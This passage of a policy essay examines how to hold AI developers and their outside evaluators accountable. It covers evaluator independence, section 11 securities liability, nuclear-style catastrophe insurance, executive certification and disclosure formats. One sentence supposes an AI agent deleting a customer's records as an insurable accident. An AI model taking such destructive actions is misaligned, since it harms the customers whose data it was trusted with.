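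Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on one client. Some try to avoid this. According to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, METR hasn't accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations, though it must compete with them for staff. An earlier version of its website, quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, said that developers had given it free computing credits. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, says on its *Support us* page that most of its money comes from grants and donations. It also has contracts with AI organizations and developed a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI.

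An assessor who refuses payment still depends on the developer for access, and the developer may not invite the assessor back after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues see this risk even for auditors whose current fee is secure. Developers also have some say over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that assessors may publish more detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review is reasonable for instructions that could help an attacker, but a dispute over "accuracy" could also delay an embarrassing result. A law could give the assessor a right of access and let a regulator settle disputes over what to remove.

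Many of the people best qualified to audit developers also own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Accountants are not allowed to own shares in a company they audit. AI experts could follow the same rule by selling their shares, which is easier for Anthropic's shares now that they trade publicly than for shares in a private company such as OpenAI.

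### Section 11

Paying auditors differently removes a reason to lie or look away. Liability adds a reason to look harder, and in a share offering it comes mainly from section 11 of the Securities Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a material fact that it needed to include, people who bought the shares can sue:

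- the company and everyone who signed the statement;
- every director, and anyone who agreed to be named in it as a future director;
- the underwriters;
- the auditor and any other expert who consented to be named, but only for the part that expert prepared or certified.

A buyer doesn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive her. She usually doesn't have to show that she read the prospectus either, but she can't recover if she already knew the truth.

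The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Any other defendant can avoid liability by proving due diligence, which for most of the document means showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true. The standard is the care that a prudent person would take with her own property. Directors and underwriters may rely on the audited accounts without investigating them, unless they have reason to doubt them, but the auditor must show that she investigated those accounts properly.

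In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court rejected the due diligence defenses of both the underwriters and the accounting firm. BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, had sold bonds with a prospectus that overstated its sales and hid its customers' trouble in paying. The underwriters' lawyers had asked managers about the business but hadn't checked the answers against contracts and other records. The accountant who looked for important changes since the last audit spent about 20 hours on the review and also took managers at their word.

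Suppose Alder leaves the contaminated wells out of its prospectus and its shares fall from $10 to $6 when a newspaper reports the contamination. An investor who bought 100 shares in the offering, and still holds them when she sues, can claim $400. If Alder proves that $1 of the fall came from a slump in farming, she gets $300. At that rate, Alder would owe $60 million on all 20 million shares. Someone who later paid $12 a share can count only $10 of that price, because damages can't exceed the offer price. The families who drank the water can't recover anything under section 11 unless they also bought shares.

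### An $81 billion offering and a $1 million fine

If a material falsehood in Anthropic's prospectus had made its shares worthless, buyers could have claimed up to the $81 billion they paid in the base offering. A total loss is an extreme case, but even if the falsehood had left the shares just 1% below the offer price, damages could have reached about $813 million. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

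The same false sentence about safety could therefore cost a developer far more in a prospectus than in a transparency report. This is partly why lawyers, bankers and accountants check a prospectus line by line. A listed developer could also face a fraud suit over a transparency report, but investors would have to prove that it made the false statement knowingly or recklessly.

Section 11 has a gap when a company's shares have risen since its offering. If Anthropic sold shares at $83, they rose to $120, and news of a hidden safety failure then cut them to $90, investors would have no damages under section 11. The first buyers would have paid less than $90, and the law would treat later buyers as having paid no more than $83.

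### Harm without a market price

Investors' losses are comparatively easy to measure because shares have a daily price and all shares of the same class are alike. Economists can compare the fall in a company's share price on the day the truth came out with how the rest of the market moved. They still argue about how much of the fall the false statement caused, but they start from the same price data.

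The patient whose surgery was delayed when criminals attacked her hospital's computers would have a much harder case. She would have to put a price on three weeks of pain, then show that the model made the attack possible and that the criminals couldn't have used a different model. If she sued over a false statement in the developer's report, she would also have to show that an honest report would have prevented the attack, perhaps because the hospital would have updated its computers.

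Following section 11, lawmakers could drop any requirement that the victim had read the report and make the developer prove that its false statement didn't contribute to the harm. These changes would help victims most after a single traceable attack, but would do little for a million people who each suffer a small loss and never learn which model caused it.

A catastrophe is a different problem, because the damage could be many times larger than everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

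*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares AI with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American reactor buys insurance, and all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than that policy covers. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost more than 20 trillion yen (nearly $200 billion at the time). The Price-Anderson cap makes victims more likely to get some money quickly, but it doesn't reduce the damage an accident causes.

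### Suits, insurance and signatures

Private suits would make enforcement depend less on one attorney general. Some are already possible, since people injured by a careless company can sue it for negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards can matter in these suits, because American courts consider what precautions were reasonable, not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 decision against the owner of tugboats that had no working radios, although most tugs at the time had none. A developer that ignored a well-known safety test might lose for the same reason.

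Suits over false disclosures would need a new measure of damages when nobody can calculate the harm. A penalty based on the company's revenue avoids the calculation. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $2 billion for a company earning what Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. This would deter a large developer much more than the Illinois fine does, and officials could impose it before anyone was hurt.

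Insurance would suit accidents that a developer could mostly pay for, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. For larger accidents, developers could be required to help pay for the damage others cause, as American nuclear reactor owners are. That would give each developer a financial reason to worry about a reckless rival. The reactor owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A shared fund for AI would still run out in a catastrophe, and developers would have less reason to be careful if their contributions didn't depend on how carefully they behaved.

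An executive who had to sign the transparency report would have good reason to ask the heads of testing and security to confirm their parts in writing, and one of them might mention a skipped test. But it is hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges over a false Sarbanes-Oxley certification. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

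Auditors' liability should be more limited. If an AI assessor were liable for all the harm a model caused, a small nonprofit couldn't insure itself and would probably stop testing. Andersen's collapse left large companies with four major audit firms to choose from, and AI developers start with fewer experienced assessors. A cap of ten times the fee would expose the auditor to $10 million on a $1 million audit, which would be a serious loss but probably still insurable. She should be liable, up to that cap, if she says she ran a test that she didn't run or misses something a careful auditor would have found, but not if an honest forecast about the model proves wrong.

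### Defensive disclosure

Lawyers who fear a lawsuit tend to add warnings and remove specific details, so greater liability could make system cards read more like the risk factors in a prospectus. A developer might replace "the model succeeded in 12% of attempts" with "the model may sometimes succeed". It might also stop running tests that could produce evidence against it.

Kierans and colleagues argue, by contrast, that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers thought that good documentation would help a nuclear operator. Their argument is plausible for records that a company keeps to show it was careful, but less convincing for records it must publish, because a plaintiff's lawyer can read those before deciding whether to sue.

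A required format would limit vague and incomplete disclosure. If the rules list the tests and demand the number of attempts and successes for each, a developer's lawyers can't replace a 12% success rate with "sometimes", and leaving a line blank is a violation. Liability for a wrong number can then be strict, since the developer has the logs to check it against.

Securities law has a workable rule for judgments such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable under section 11 merely because an opinion it sincerely held turned out to be wrong. It may be liable if the statement is misleading because it left out facts about the basis for the opinion, for example that the company's lawyers had advised the opposite. Under a similar rule, an AI developer wouldn't be liable merely because it sincerely considered a model safe and was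 mistaken, but it could be liable if it concealed that its outside testers had advised against the release.
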